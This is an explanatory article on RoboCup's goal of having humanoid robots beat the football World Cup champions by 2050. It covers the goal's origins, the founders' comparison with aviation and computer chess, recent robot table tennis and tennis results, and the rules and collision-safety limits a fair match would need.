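# RoboCup's 2050 goal: can humanoid robots beat the football World Cup champions?

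## What RoboCup set out to do, and why football followed chess

RoboCup is a yearly international competition and research meeting for robots that play football (soccer). It began in Nagoya, Japan, in 1997, and its founders set a goal far beyond what robots could do that year, usually called the 2050 goal. According to RoboCup's statement of purpose, *Objective*, by the middle of the 21st century "a team of fully autonomous humanoid ..." against the human team that won the most recent World Cup, under the official rules of FIFA, football's world governing body.

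"Fully autonomous" means that the robots play without remote control and people pass on only the referee's decisions. The term is less specific about where the computing happens. *The RoboCup Physical Agent Challenge* (Asada, Stone and colleagues, 1997) allowed a robot player's computers to be on the robot or away from it, with a radio link to carry at least the referee's commands. "Humanoid" means having two legs, two arms and a head, and in RoboCup also roughly human proportions and senses. That excludes wheels, and presumably also the all-round camera lens that the same paper recommended for the robots of 1997.

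FIFA's rules require eleven players a side on a full-size pitch, whereas a team of real robots in Nagoya had at most five players on a small walled field. The opponent would depend on the date of the match, because the World Cup is held every four years. If FIFA keeps to that cycle, 2050 will be a World Cup year, and a match that spring would be against the 2046 champions. The official goal gives a looser deadline than most retellings do, because "the middle of the 21st century" could mean a few years before or after 2050. RoboCup's website for its humanoid competition, however, gives 2050 outright.

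RoboCup splits its football into leagues, each tackling part of the problem. The Simulation League's players are software. Small wheeled robots play in the Small Size League, and waist-high wheeled robots play five a side with a full-size ball in the Middle Size League. A league for Sony's four-legged robots became official in 1999 (Tadokoro, Sklar and Kaminka, 2003). In the Standard Platform League, all teams used the same robot, which for many years was the small humanoid Nao. The Humanoid League, for two-legged robots, started in 2002. For 2026, RoboCup merged these last two into the Humanoid Soccer League, with Small, Middle and Large Divisions.

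### From the Robot J-League to Nagoya

The idea of robots playing football first appeared in print in 1992, in a paper by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia. In its own history, RoboCup credits Mackworth with this but traces the competition to a separate group in Japan, which met in Tokyo in October 1992 to discuss grand challenges for artificial intelligence. The group studied whether robot football was technically feasible, what it would cost and how it might affect society, and also drafted rules and built prototypes. In June 1993 Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided to launch a contest under the working name Robot J-League, after Japan's new professional football league. Within a month so many researchers abroad had asked to join that the organisers renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative, or RoboCup.

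Academic approval took longer. Asada recalled in *RoboCup* (2004), by Burkhard, Asada and colleagues, that a conference rejected the first RoboCup paper in 1994, which pushed its promoters towards small workshops. In August 1995, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal, they announced a first tournament for 1997, giving teams two years to build robots and find money. A rehearsal in Osaka in November 1996 drew eight teams, all competing in simulation. Real middle-size robots appeared only in a demonstration.

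In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The match gave RoboCup's founders an argument for robot football, but not the idea, since their plan was already almost four years old. In a greeting to participants, RoboCup (1997) opened by describing Deep Blue's win as the successful end of a quest of more than forty years, and proposed robot football as the project for the coming century.

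The first tournament ran in Nagoya from 25 to 28 August 1997. More than 40 teams took part, including simulation teams, and *RoboCup-97* (Noda, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reported over 5,000 spectators and 70 international media outlets. RoboCup had warned ticket holders in a public notice that building football robots was very difficult and that games would probably not start on time. Games often stopped because robots had bumped into the walls or lost sight of the ball, according to Kids Web Japan's *Soccer Tournament for Robots* (1997).

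### When the founders wrote down the date

Accounts differ on when humanoids and the deadline became part of the goal. Smithsonian Magazine gives the full goal, including FIFA rules and the mid-century deadline, as the stated objective of the teams that met in Nagoya in 1997. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the early organisers, wrote in her introduction to the 2004 article with Burkhard and colleagues that the founders stated the goal "back in 1996".

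The founders' publications from the time fit neither account very well. The abstract of *RoboCup* (Kitano, Asada and colleagues, 1997), an article in *AI Magazine*, gives the final target as "a world cup with real robots", which is a tournament among machines. The 1997 greeting to participants mentions neither humanoids nor a target date. In September 1997, a month after Nagoya, Asada and colleagues wrote that some of the challenges "will take a few decades to meet", and put two-legged players at the end of a list of long-term problems, after four-legged and six-legged robots.

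The founding paper, *RoboCup*, appeared in 1998 in the proceedings of the Nagoya meeting. It treats Deep Blue's victory as recent, so Kitano, Asada and colleagues were still revising it after May 1997. They set the ultimate goal as a robot team that beats Brazil's World Cup team, Brazil having won in 1994, and expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". In a separate part on hardware, they wrote that the ideal player would run and kick with its legs, throw with its arms and head the ball with its head. A whole team of such robots seemed impossible with the technology of the day, so they assigned humanoids to a demonstration track for the time being. The paper already contains most of the later 2050 goal, though in separate passages and without a deadline.

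Other evidence from these years points the same way. On the website that Kitano's laboratory kept in 1997 and 1998, RoboCup listed a Humanoid League and a track for remote-controlled play as possible future additions. As late as July 1999, Andrew (1999), in *RoboCup-97*, quoted the long-term goal as beating a human champion team, again without mentioning humanoids or a date. This is weaker evidence than its date suggests, because Andrew was reviewing the 1997 proceedings and was probably repeating their wording.

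The most likely source of the change is *RoboCup Humanoid Challenge* (1998), a paper that Kitano and Asada presented at a robotics conference in Victoria. Its subtitle plays on Neil Armstrong's words from the Moon. Later researchers on humanoid robots trace the 2050 goal to this paper. The goal certainly included both humanoids and the year by November 2000, because both appear in *RoboCup-2000* by Stone, Asada and colleagues (2000). In June 2002 Burkhard, Duhaut and colleagues (2002) printed the full sentence in *The road to RoboCup 2050* and asked how close the field was to achieving the goal.

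The aim of beating the human champions dates from 1997 at the latest, and perhaps from 1996, as Veloso remembered. The humanoid requirement and the deadline probably came in 1998. Someone may well have stated the full goal aloud in Nagoya before it appeared in print, which would reconcile the accounts. The order matters to anyone reading the goal as a prediction, because the mid-century date came after the founders had published estimates of the time needed that ranged from a few decades to possibly centuries.

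### Five differences between chess and football

Kitano and colleagues used a table comparing chess and football on five points to explain why football was the right problem after chess. RoboCup has kept this table in its statement of purpose.

Football differs from chess first in having a dynamic environment. A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but on a pitch the ball keeps rolling, and a gap between two defenders can close before a midfielder's pass reaches it. Footballers also all act at once instead of taking turns. According to Asada and colleagues, a robot has no time to analyse the situation and work out a plan, so it has to kick immediately, or dribble if no opponent is near and wait for a better option.

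Chess and football also differ in the information available to players. Both chess players can see every piece, but a footballer sees only part of the game. A defender may hide the striker behind him, and the wall of players at a free kick may block the goalkeeper's view of the ball. The fourth point, sensing, is about the form in which information arrives. A chess program receives a move as a symbol, such as "knight to f3", which leaves no doubt about which piece went where. A football robot receives a camera image and must first work out which part of it is the ball. In the late 1990s researchers simplified this with colour, for instance by using a red ball, a blue goal and yellow opponents. Even so, slight changes in the lighting upset the robots' colour recognition, and programmers had to readjust the settings by hand at the venue.

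Finally, a single chess program controls all sixteen of its pieces, while each player in a football team decides for itself, with a partial view and little chance to talk. A pass into empty space works only if the passer and the runner independently choose the same space at the same moment.

All five points concern perception, decision and coordination, and none concerns the body. Deep Blue did not need one, since a member of IBM's team moved the pieces for it, but a football robot has to run, turn, jump, fall and get up. The founders knew this. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kitano and colleagues asked for compact, powerful motors, and Asada and colleagues listed better batteries among the long-term needs. Still, the comparison with chess is a case for football as a problem in artificial intelligence, and a robot could overcome all five difficulties and still be too slow to reach the ball.

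### Standard problem and landmark project

RoboCup's founders gave it two purposes. One was to serve as a standard problem, a shared task on which researchers can compare methods. Chess had done this for search programs, which look ahead through possible moves. RoboCup attributes that success partly to chess's rating system, which let anyone follow a program's strength as a number.

RoboCup copies this only in part. Chess programs played people throughout their development and earned ratings on the same scale as grandmasters, so an observer in 1990 could see how far the best program was below the champion. RoboCup teams mostly play each other, so a league table ranks them only against other robots. RoboCup also reviews its rules every year and changes them to bring play closer to real conditions. In 1998, for example, it announced that it planned to ban cameras above the field, might later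 remove the walls, and would introduce offside as the technology improved. Changing the rules is sensible for research because it stops teams from perfecting tricks that work only in an artificial setting, but it also means that a team's results in different years do not measure the same thing.

The founders also wanted RoboCup to be a landmark project, by which they meant one whose goal has little direct economic value but forces people to invent useful technology on the way. They distinguished this from a grand challenge, where reaching the goal itself changes society, although RoboCup's own statement of purpose also calls the 2050 goal a grand challenge. Their model was Apollo. They argued that putting a few astronauts on the Moon brought almost no direct economic return, but that the technology developed for it strengthened American industry for years. They thought a good landmark goal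 must appeal to the public and be too hard to reach without a series of breakthroughs.

Apollo also had stepping stones, the Mercury and Gemini flights, and the founders wanted the same for football. Besides the ultimate goal, they set what they called a more modest one, a robot team that plays like human players but doesn't have to beat anyone. The first subgoal was easier still, to build real and simulated teams that play reasonably well under modified rules.

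### A goal and a forecast

People judge a goal differently from a forecast, even when both describe the same outcome and date. If the World Cup champions can still beat the robots after 2050, a forecast of robot victory will have been wrong, but the goal may still have served its purpose. Success in a landmark project is also hard to forecast safely, because the target is meant to lie beyond known methods.

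RoboCup's famous sentence about 2050 states a goal rather than a prediction. Its wording, "shall win", is that of a rule or contract, and RoboCup introduces it as something its founders "proposed". Veloso wrote more bluntly in 2004, in the introduction to the article by Burkhard and colleagues, that the founders meant it "not as an exact scientific goal, but as an audacious challenge to pursue". The founders attached no probability to it in their statement of purpose.

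Around that sentence, though, the founders did predict that success would take decades and that even the first subgoal would "undoubtedly" produce technology useful to a broad range of industries. They came closest to forecasting a date when they compared the work to two earlier advances, from the Wright brothers to Apollo and from the first computers to Deep Blue, and wrote that a humanoid footballer requires "an equally long period". They put each advance at fifty years, although the first took 66, from the flight of 1903 to the Moon landing of 1969. Read strictly, this is an estimate of the time needed, and it leaves open whether fifty years will be enough. The wording also became more confident between versions. The 1998 paper has decades "if not centuries", while an almost identical sentence in the present statement of purpose mentions only decades.

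Later retellings made the goal sound even more like a prediction. As Asada, Mayer and colleagues put it in *The RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League*, the human champions are going to play the best robot team in 2050 and are going to lose. One of them had helped launch the project in 1993, and the sentence has at least a touch of showmanship. But someone who first meets the goal in that form, or in a headline, will take it for an expert prediction. The founders' only argument for the date as a prediction is the comparison with aircraft and chess computers.

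## The argument from aviation and computer chess

RoboCup's founders counted 50 years from the first working machine to a famous triumph in both aviation and computer chess. At that pace, a football project begun in 1997 would take until about 2050. RoboCup says both took "only" 50 years, so the founders evidently wanted the span to seem surprisingly short.

### Checking the arithmetic

Aviation took 66 years to get from the Wright brothers' first flight to the Moon landing, and after the first fifty nobody had put even a satellite into orbit. Chess came much closer to fifty years. ENIAC, which many historians count as the first general-purpose electronic computer, was running by the end of 1945, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 52 years later. The 2050 deadline falls 53 years after the Nagoya tournament, so it nearly matches the chess span. The aviation span would move the deadline to 2063, which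 is late even for "the middle of the 21st century".

The length of these spans also depends on which events mark the start and end. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of technological progress, counts 49 years for chess. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* starts with the first complete chess program, in 1957, rather than the first computer, and ends in 2006, when the best program's rating first exceeded the best human's. Counting from 1957 to Deep Blue gives 40 years. For Apollo, one could count from May 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, which gives eight years.

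| From | To | Years | Same span counted from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | Moon landing, 1969 | 66 | 2063 |
| Kennedy's commitment, 1961 | Moon landing, 1969 | 8 | 2005 |
| ENIAC, 1945 | Deep Blue's win, 1997 | 52 | 2049 |
| First complete chess program, 1957 | Deep Blue's win, 1997 | 40 | 2037 |
| First complete chess program, 1957 | Best program outrates best human, 2006 | 49 | 2046 |

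The starting point for football is just as uncertain. The founders counted from their first tournament, where the physical robots ran on wheels. Waseda University in Tokyo had already built a full-size walking humanoid, WABOT-1, in 1973, and counting fifty years from then gives 2023. Counting from the first Humanoid League in 2002 gives 2052, or 2068 if football takes the 66 years used for aviation.

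### What two successes can support

Even with the right dates, the founders used only two projects, both of which they already knew had succeeded. Such a sample can be used to estimate how long a successful project takes, but not how likely a project is to succeed. A fair sample would also include projects that people pursued for just as long without success. Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion since the 1950s, for example, and no fusion plant supplies a grid yet.

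The projects also had very different resources. Apollo cost about $25 billion in the money of the time and employed some 400,000 people at its peak, whereas RoboCup has depended mainly on university teams. This objection has weakened recently because companies now develop humanoids for reasons unrelated to football. China shipped more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to an industry report cited in the China News Service article *当机器人在“冰丝带”挥拍* (2026). Few of those robots will play football, but football teams can buy the same motors and batteries.

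The founders' defenders can reply that nobody meant the comparison as a calculation. In the same passage, RoboCup concedes that the goal "may sound overly ambitious" but argues that it is still worth setting. In Engadget's *After 25 years, we still don't see bicycle kicks at the RoboCup*, long-time RoboCup researcher Peter Stone also compares the competition to Apollo, but to explain why such a goal is worth pursuing. When Matheson (2014) asked about the deadline, Veloso answered that it was "hard to predict what will happen in 2050" but that the field was on the right path.

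This reply is fair to most of the passage. Anyone who thinks it absurd that robots could go from stumbling to being world champions within a lifetime should be less sure after considering the progress from the first powered flight in 1903 to the Moon landing in 1969. But the founders also expected football to take equally long, and two examples can't support that prediction.

### How well people forecast chess

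Chess is the better documented of the two cases, and the record includes forecasts. In the most famous one, the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition", but it took forty. Simon (1998) confirmed in an email that they made the prediction at a meeting in 1957 and published it the following year.

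They had reasons for their optimism. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they pointed out that one computer already played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and that several knew the rudiments of chess. They extrapolated from the speed of these first steps, which turned out to be easier than the later ones. *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov's defeat, attributes the failure to grossly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model.

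A forecaster in the 1980s had much more evidence. David Levy, a Scottish international master who had won a bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, took the performance ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend until it reached world-champion level. According to Whitley (1993), in an online discussion, this gave a date of 1994. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so Levy's eight-year forecast was three years too early. Judged by when the ratings crossed, in 2006, it was twelve years too early.

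Levy could draw that graph because chess ratings have a precise meaning. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The expected score is 0.5 for equal players and about 0.91 for a player rated 400 points higher. Rybka 1.2, the program that took the lead in 2006, was rated 2902 to Kasparov's 2851, and that 51-point gap implies an expected score of about 0.57. The exact year is somewhat uncertain because, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the computer ratings come from a Swedish list based on games between programs on standard hardware, and ratings from separate pools of players may not be on the same scale. But the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 at the end of 2006, so the date cannot be far wrong.

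The same data show that winning one match is weak evidence of being the stronger player. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and narrowly beat him in 1997, and AI Impacts points out that the win does not imply a higher rating. Robots could meet the 2050 goal by winning a single game of football, a low-scoring sport in which the weaker side often wins.

AI Impacts describes the progress of chess programs since 1951 as "fairly regular", and the main reason was hardware. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) credited a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. That is about 23 doublings, many of which came from faster chips. Faster chips also help a football robot, which has to interpret camera images, but motors, gears and batteries have never improved nearly as fast.

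The board game Go shows that even existing trends can be poor guides to the future. Amateurs could beat Go programs until the early 2000s, according to an essay in The Conversation on why football followed chess. Researchers then introduced a search method that samples promising moves, and later combined it with deep neural networks. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, decades earlier than someone extrapolating in 2005 would have predicted.

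### Why football robots have no such rating

Football already has a suitable scale. FIFA has ranked national teams with a version of the Elo formula since 2018, so a robot team could aim for the World Cup champions' rating. But robot teams lack results against people, and one that wins every game in its own league might still be far worse than a village side.

A rating also requires opponents of roughly the same strength. If a team loses every game, its results only set an upper limit on its rating, because a side 800 points weaker than its opponents and a side 2,000 points weaker would both lose nearly every time. Chess programs of the 1960s and 1970s entered ordinary tournaments, where they sometimes beat club players. A humanoid team cannot join a Sunday league in the same way, because it would need opponents willing to be tackled by heavy machines and would have to play by the league's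 rules. So forecasters of robot football, like Simon and Newell, have seen impressive first steps but have no measure of how far the machines are from the champion.

### Table tennis, where robots now beat professionals

Racket sports offer a partial substitute. They require fast perception and movement, and a robot can play them against world-ranked players without physical contact. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), engineers built the first table tennis robots in 1983. Progress was slow for a long time. As recently as May 2025, Alvy's *Un proyecto para construir un robot que juegue al tenis de mesa* described a Google DeepMind arm that easily beat novices but could not cope with experts.

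Sony's robot Ace has gone much further. Nine ordinary cameras and three event-based vision systems, which register only changes in the scene, surround the court. They track the ball's position 200 times a second and measure its spin up to 700 times a second. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, converts these measurements into movements of an eight-jointed arm. The whole process takes 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite human player.

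In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against top amateurs and lost both matches against professionals, as Semafor's *Robot makes table tennis history* reported. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the following spring Ace played eight current or recent professionals and beat seven of them at least once. External umpires attended the matches against four of the eight. In those matches, Ace won every time against two women, Miu Hirano, a former world number five, and Miyuu Kihara, then number 26. It won half its matches against one lower-ranked man and a third against another. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

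Regular opponents might do better against Ace, since each player was meeting it for the first time and Hirano said that she could not read its intentions as she would a person's. Sony AI states that the matches followed official rules, but several games ended 11–10, and the international rules require a two-point lead. These qualifications are small, and neither changes the main finding that a robot can now beat professionals at a fast physical sport.

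Table tennis robots took 43 years to go from the first prototypes to wins over ranked professionals, which is close to the fifty years RoboCup's founders allowed, though this example was also picked after it succeeded. Sony began its project in 2020 with attempts to juggle a ball. Its robot later went from losing to professionals to beating them in about a year, mostly through retraining, helped by lighter parts and stronger motors. Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. If football robots follow table tennis instead, they could look hopeless against good players until shortly before they win.

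Ace's learning method should carry over to football. Its network learned in simulation and worked on the real arm without further training, and researchers can train a kick or a sprint in the same way. Ace's body would not suit football, because it has no legs and never has to keep its balance. It also sees the table from a dozen positions at once, which RoboCup's limit on humanoid senses would forbid. Ace covers a few metres and has no teammates, whereas a football team needs tactics and strategy from eleven players at once. Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that most of the learning went into skill and that tactics and strategy still had room to improve.

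Humanoids have also begun to play table tennis, at a lower level. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that twelve teams entered the first official humanoid table tennis event, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, and that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0. A humanoid from the company AgiBot also exchanged rallies with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. These robots have legs, but they too depend on external cameras, with ten mounted around the table and none on the robots themselves, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

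### Tennis on two legs

Tennis is closer to football than table tennis is, because the player has to run. The best measurements come from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*. They recorded five hours of separate strokes and steps by five amateurs in an area of three by five metres, and trained a controller that could reproduce the movements. A second network then learned in simulation to combine them and correct the wrist so that the racket met the ball.

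On a real Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, the system returned 90.9% of forehands and 77.8% of backhands into the court during rallies with people. The percentages fit a small sample of 20 balls, with ten of eleven forehands and seven of nine backhands returned. The task was also easier than in simulation, where a return had to land within 2.5 metres of a target. Real returns only had to land in the court, and on average they missed the target by more than three metres. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the ball. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that returning balls differs from a real two-player match, and suggested that reaching professional level may require robots to train against each other.

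Five months later, on 22 August 2026, a larger Galbot humanoid faced Zheng Jie at the opening of the Beijing games, in what the organisers billed as the first singles match between a person and a robot. It stood about 1.75 metres tall and saw the ball with two cameras, according to *全球首款全自主打网球机器人亮相，与运动员开展人机混双对打* (2026), from the technology site IT之家. If it relied on those cameras alone, the team had removed the main limitation of the March experiment. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes it trading forehands and backhands with Zheng and reading her slices. A high, looping ball then drew it out of position, and it fell flat on its back but got up within seconds.

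The event was more a demonstration than a contest, and Global Times reported no score. Zheng was once ranked 15th in the world and reached a Wimbledon semi-final in 2008, but The Next Web's *Galbot Robots complete 100 consecutive rallies against a tennis champion* notes that she retired a decade ago and that the claim of full autonomy comes from Galbot itself. The Next Web says the robot played the rally of more than 100 shots against Zheng, while 中国新闻网 says it faced two people. IT之家 credits the robot with a forehand success rate of 90.9%, the same figure as in March, so it probably describes the smaller robot's eleven forehands.

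Even on a cautious reading, a humanoid ran, swung a racket, fell and got up while responding to a skilled person's shots. A football player needs all of these abilities apart from using a racket. Training is also coming to depend less on specially recorded data. *ATHLETE* (October 2026) describes a humanoid that learned forehands, backhands and rallies from general movement data and ordinary tennis videos, without specially recorded tennis strokes. Ordinary football videos are also plentiful.

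But a net separates tennis players, so Zheng could unbalance the Galbot robot only by where she put the ball. A football defender can also shoulder-charge the robot, and takes the ball if its first touch runs a metre too far. The Galbot robot also had about a second between shots to get back into position. None of the racket-sport results shows how a humanoid would cope with an opponent competing for the same ball.

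## What would count as beating the champions

The 2050 goal specifies humanoids, FIFA's rules and the World Cup holders as opponents, but it doesn't limit how fast or strong the robots may be or how hard they may tackle. Someone has to decide those limits once robots compete with people for the ball. Without them, two people could watch the same match and disagree about whether the robots had met the goal, so nobody could say whether a forecast had been right.

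### FIFA's rules assume human players

Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), in *The human in the loop*, point out that FIFA's rules don't restrict players' size, shape or "actuators" (the motors and other parts that move a robot). A team could fill its goal with a machine 7.32 metres wide and 2.44 metres high and never concede. Another could give a robot a cannon that fires the ball into the corner of the net faster than any goalkeeper can react. Neither machine would show spectators anything new, and Rossi and colleagues expect that nobody would be "particularly impressed".

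The word "humanoid" in RoboCup's 2050 goal rules out a goalkeeper shaped to fill the goalmouth and a wheeled machine that fires the ball. It would still allow a robot that kicks with a compressed-air piston hidden in its shin, or one with human proportions that is three metres tall.

The rules lack such limits because human players have never needed them. But the rules do forbid players to wear or use electronic communication equipment, apart from approved tracking devices. A referee who read this literally could bar any robot with a radio, or perhaps any robot at all. A match "under FIFA rules" would therefore need a special version of those rules.

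RoboCup's leagues already play under modified versions of FIFA's laws. The Middle Size League rulebook from RoboCup (2016) reprints those laws with the league's changes marked. In the Humanoid League's 2006 rules, RoboCup acknowledged that they deviated from FIFA's laws "in many points" and said it intended to reduce the differences, with matches against people in mind. RoboCup (2024) still described the humanoid rules only as "inspired by" the Laws of the Game, and nobody has yet written the rules for the match against the World Cup champions.

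### Why chess and Go needed no such limits

In chess and Go, a computer could choose its moves by any method. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and hardly anyone objected that this wasn't chess. People agreed that the game consists of choosing moves and that a machine that chose better moves was the better player.

They also agreed to ignore the physical part of chess. As Veloso observes in Nautilus' *The Unexpected Humanity of Robot Soccer*, IBM could have given Deep Blue robotic arms in 1997, but building a robot that could handle any set of pieces on any board in any light would have been far harder. If the rules had required such a robot, a machine would probably have needed many more years to beat a world champion. So the date of the computers' victory depended partly on how the contest was defined, although nobody argued about the definition at the time.

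Football has no physical part that everyone would agree to ignore. Rossi and colleagues ask whether it is still football if one player runs twice as fast as the others, if a player can score without passing, or if a single program controls the whole team. The first two questions are hard to answer because crowds already admire fast wingers and famous solo goals, which differ from these cases only in degree. A winger twice as fast as everyone else would spoil the game, but one who is 10% faster wouldn't, so any limit has to include a number.

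### The proposed restrictions

Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) proposed restrictions on robot teams in *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, a chapter in a popular book on football and philosophy. As Rossi and colleagues summarise them, a robot must not be too fast, too strong or too precise to count as human-like. Teammates must differ somewhat in ability and may communicate only through sounds that people can hear. A robot coach must be in a similar position to a human one.

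The restriction on precision matters as much as those on speed and strength. Even the best free-kick takers miss most of the time. A robot with only human kicking power would score from almost every foul near the penalty area if it could repeat its best shot to the centimetre.

Requiring differences between teammates closes another loophole. Designers could otherwise build one robot as fast as the fastest winger and as tall as the tallest goalkeeper, and make eleven copies. Each copy would be within human limits, but no human team is like that, because human teams have to trade one quality against another. *Foul 2050* (Haddadin, Laue and colleagues, 2007) cites average heights of about 176 centimetres for strikers, 185 for defenders and 190 for goalkeepers, and notes that heavy players can't do the job of a quick playmaker.

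The rules on sound and coaching keep the robots from being controlled as a single player. With a fast radio link, every robot could share its sensor data with all the others, and a computer on the bench could direct each run. Each player deciding for itself is one of the five differences from chess that made football interesting to RoboCup's founders, and central control would remove it.

Rossi and colleagues present their paper as a revision and extension of the 2010 chapter, and they develop the rule on sound furthest. They propose a sound network in which each robot tells the others where it has seen or heard opponents nearby. People would have to be able to hear the signals without discomfort, but the signals wouldn't have to be speech. A league could introduce the network gradually by disabling the robots' wireless equipment during a match, so that they have to use sound instead. Rossi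 and colleagues suggest gestures for longer distances, where sound fades.

This proposal follows the wording of the 2010 rule but may defeat its purpose. When a footballer shouts for a pass, the opponents hear it too and can react. They would also hear a burst of coded chirps, but they couldn't understand it. Rossi and colleagues recognise that people would be unable to read robots that don't use speech, and that players would trust them less. A rule requiring signals that opponents can understand would be closer to the original intention.

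They also want robots to listen to their opponents, for example for the deep breath before a sprint or the sound of running feet. The Humanoid League forbids lidar, which measures distance with lasers, because people have no equivalent sense. Hearing is a human sense, so that principle would still allow a robot to hear far better than any human player. The rules would need a numerical limit here too, but Rossi and colleagues propose none for any of the restrictions. They give the fastest known human running speed, Usain Bolt's 44.72 kilometres per hour. A limit at that speed would be human-like in a sense, but it would allow all eleven robots to run as fast as Bolt.

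Some philosophers would ask for more than a win within agreed limits. *Will robots ever play sports?* (2016) argues that a robot that seems to be doing something isn't necessarily doing it, and treats sport as a kind of Turing test for telling artificial intelligence from humans. A forecaster needs something an observer can check. One possible test is to show judges the players only as moving dots and see whether they can pick out the robots.

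### What happens in a collision

Limits on speed and strength would also protect the opponents. Physical contact is "a normal and acceptable part of the game" under FIFA's 2006 laws, as quoted by Haddadin and colleagues. The researchers took 29 scenes of contact from two 2006 World Cup matches, the final and an unusually rough game between Portugal and the Netherlands, and considered what would have happened if one player had been a robot. Engineers design industrial robots to do people no harm at all, but the researchers presumed that such a robot "could never win" at football. They proposed instead that a match against robots should be no more dangerous than an ordinary match.

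Rossi and colleagues show that the wheeled robots of the Middle Size League are far from safe. These robots may weigh up to 40 kilograms and can reach 4 metres per second, so their momentum can reach 40 × 4 = 160 kg m/s. The average force in a collision is the change in momentum divided by the time it takes. If a person's body stops a robot with that momentum in 0.01 seconds, the average force is 160 / 0.01 = 16,000 newtons, about the weight of a 1.6-tonne car.

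The paper calls the 160 "kinetic energy", but the units are those of momentum. The kinetic energy is ½ × 40 × 4² = 320 joules. The mistake doesn't affect the force, which padding designers can calculate either from momentum and stopping time or from energy and stopping distance. A robot that slows steadily from 4 metres per second averages 2 metres per second, so in 0.01 seconds it travels 2 centimetres. Dividing 320 joules by 0.02 metres gives 16 kN again.

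Padding lowers the force by lengthening the collision. For the same robot, the figures are:

| Stopping distance | Stopping time | Average force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.005 s | 32 kN |
| 2 cm | 0.01 s | 16 kN |
| 5 cm | 0.025 s | 6.4 kN |
| 10 cm | 0.05 s | 3.2 kN |

These figures assume that the person can't move, like a player pinned against a post. A standing 76-kilogram player who was free to move would be pushed backwards, reducing the force from 16 kN to about 10.5 kN. A player running towards the robot would be hit harder.

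Engineers who build such robots agree that they are dangerous. In *Risk Evaluation of Robot Soccer with Humans in RoboCup MSL*, Olthuis, Beumer and colleagues (2022) scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for probability and for severity, then multiplied the two. A fast robot hitting a person, which they expected to break bones, scored 16 out of 25, the highest on their list. They considered a one-centimetre border insufficient and proposed thicker foam. They also reported that at every tournament some team loses control of a robot, which usually hits the safety barrier.

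Foam alone won't be enough to cushion a collision with a humanoid at football speed. A robot that weighed 76 kilograms, about the average for players at the 2002 World Cup, and ran at 8 metres per second would have a kinetic energy of 2,432 joules. To keep the average force at 3.2 kN, it would have to stop over 76 centimetres, which would require too thick a layer of foam for a footballer. A human player of the same weight and speed has just as much energy, but flesh gives way, joints bend, and people turn or raise an arm before they hit each other.

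That is why *Kick it with Elasticity* (Haddadin, Laue and colleagues, 2009) recommends elastic joints. In a stiff robot, the gears connect each motor rigidly to the limb, so a person hit by the forearm also has to stop the motor. A spring in the joint lets the motor keep turning for a moment while the forearm stops, so the person feels a lighter object. Springs don't help when the limb is fully stretched, so the robot must avoid collisions in that position. Haddadin and colleagues say a robot's padded elbow could even do less damage than a human player's.

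Other dangers depend on software or the rules. A robot that mistook a fallen goalkeeper's head for the ball could kill him, so its ball recognition has to be extremely reliable. A ball kicked by a person rarely causes serious head injury, but Haddadin and colleagues calculated that one travelling 50% faster would be much more dangerous. They concluded that robots could not make up for a lack of intelligence with "brute force". Safety therefore rules out robots that shoot much harder than people, even if the rules of football allow them.

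### Robots that always give way

A robot could also protect people by keeping out of their way, but opponents would soon notice. Rossi and colleagues describe two players running for the same ball, each judging whether the other will pull out and whether the ball is worth the risk of injury. If one is known to avoid every collision, the other can keep running.

Suppose a robot gives way with probability *p*, winning the ball is worth *b* to a human player, and a collision would do him harm *c*. On average, he gains by going for the ball if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If a collision is nine times as bad for him as winning the ball is good, he should go for it whenever the robot gives way more than 90% of the time. Against a robot that always gives way, he should go for it every time, however much he fears injury.

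The same formula suggests that robots could deter opponents without being reckless, since in this example they would need to stand their ground only slightly more than one time in ten. But players would have to believe the threat, and some would test it. Robots that never gave way would struggle to find opponents because, as Rossi and colleagues put it, no sensible person would agree to play against a team that valued winning above the players' bodies.

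Their evidence that people would exploit cautious robots comes from outside sport. Drivers behave more recklessly around self-driving cars because they expect the cars to put safety first, and people have abused robots in shopping malls. The comparison is weaker because neither setting has a referee, but professional footballers have a stronger motive than shoppers and more practice at finding out what they can get away with.

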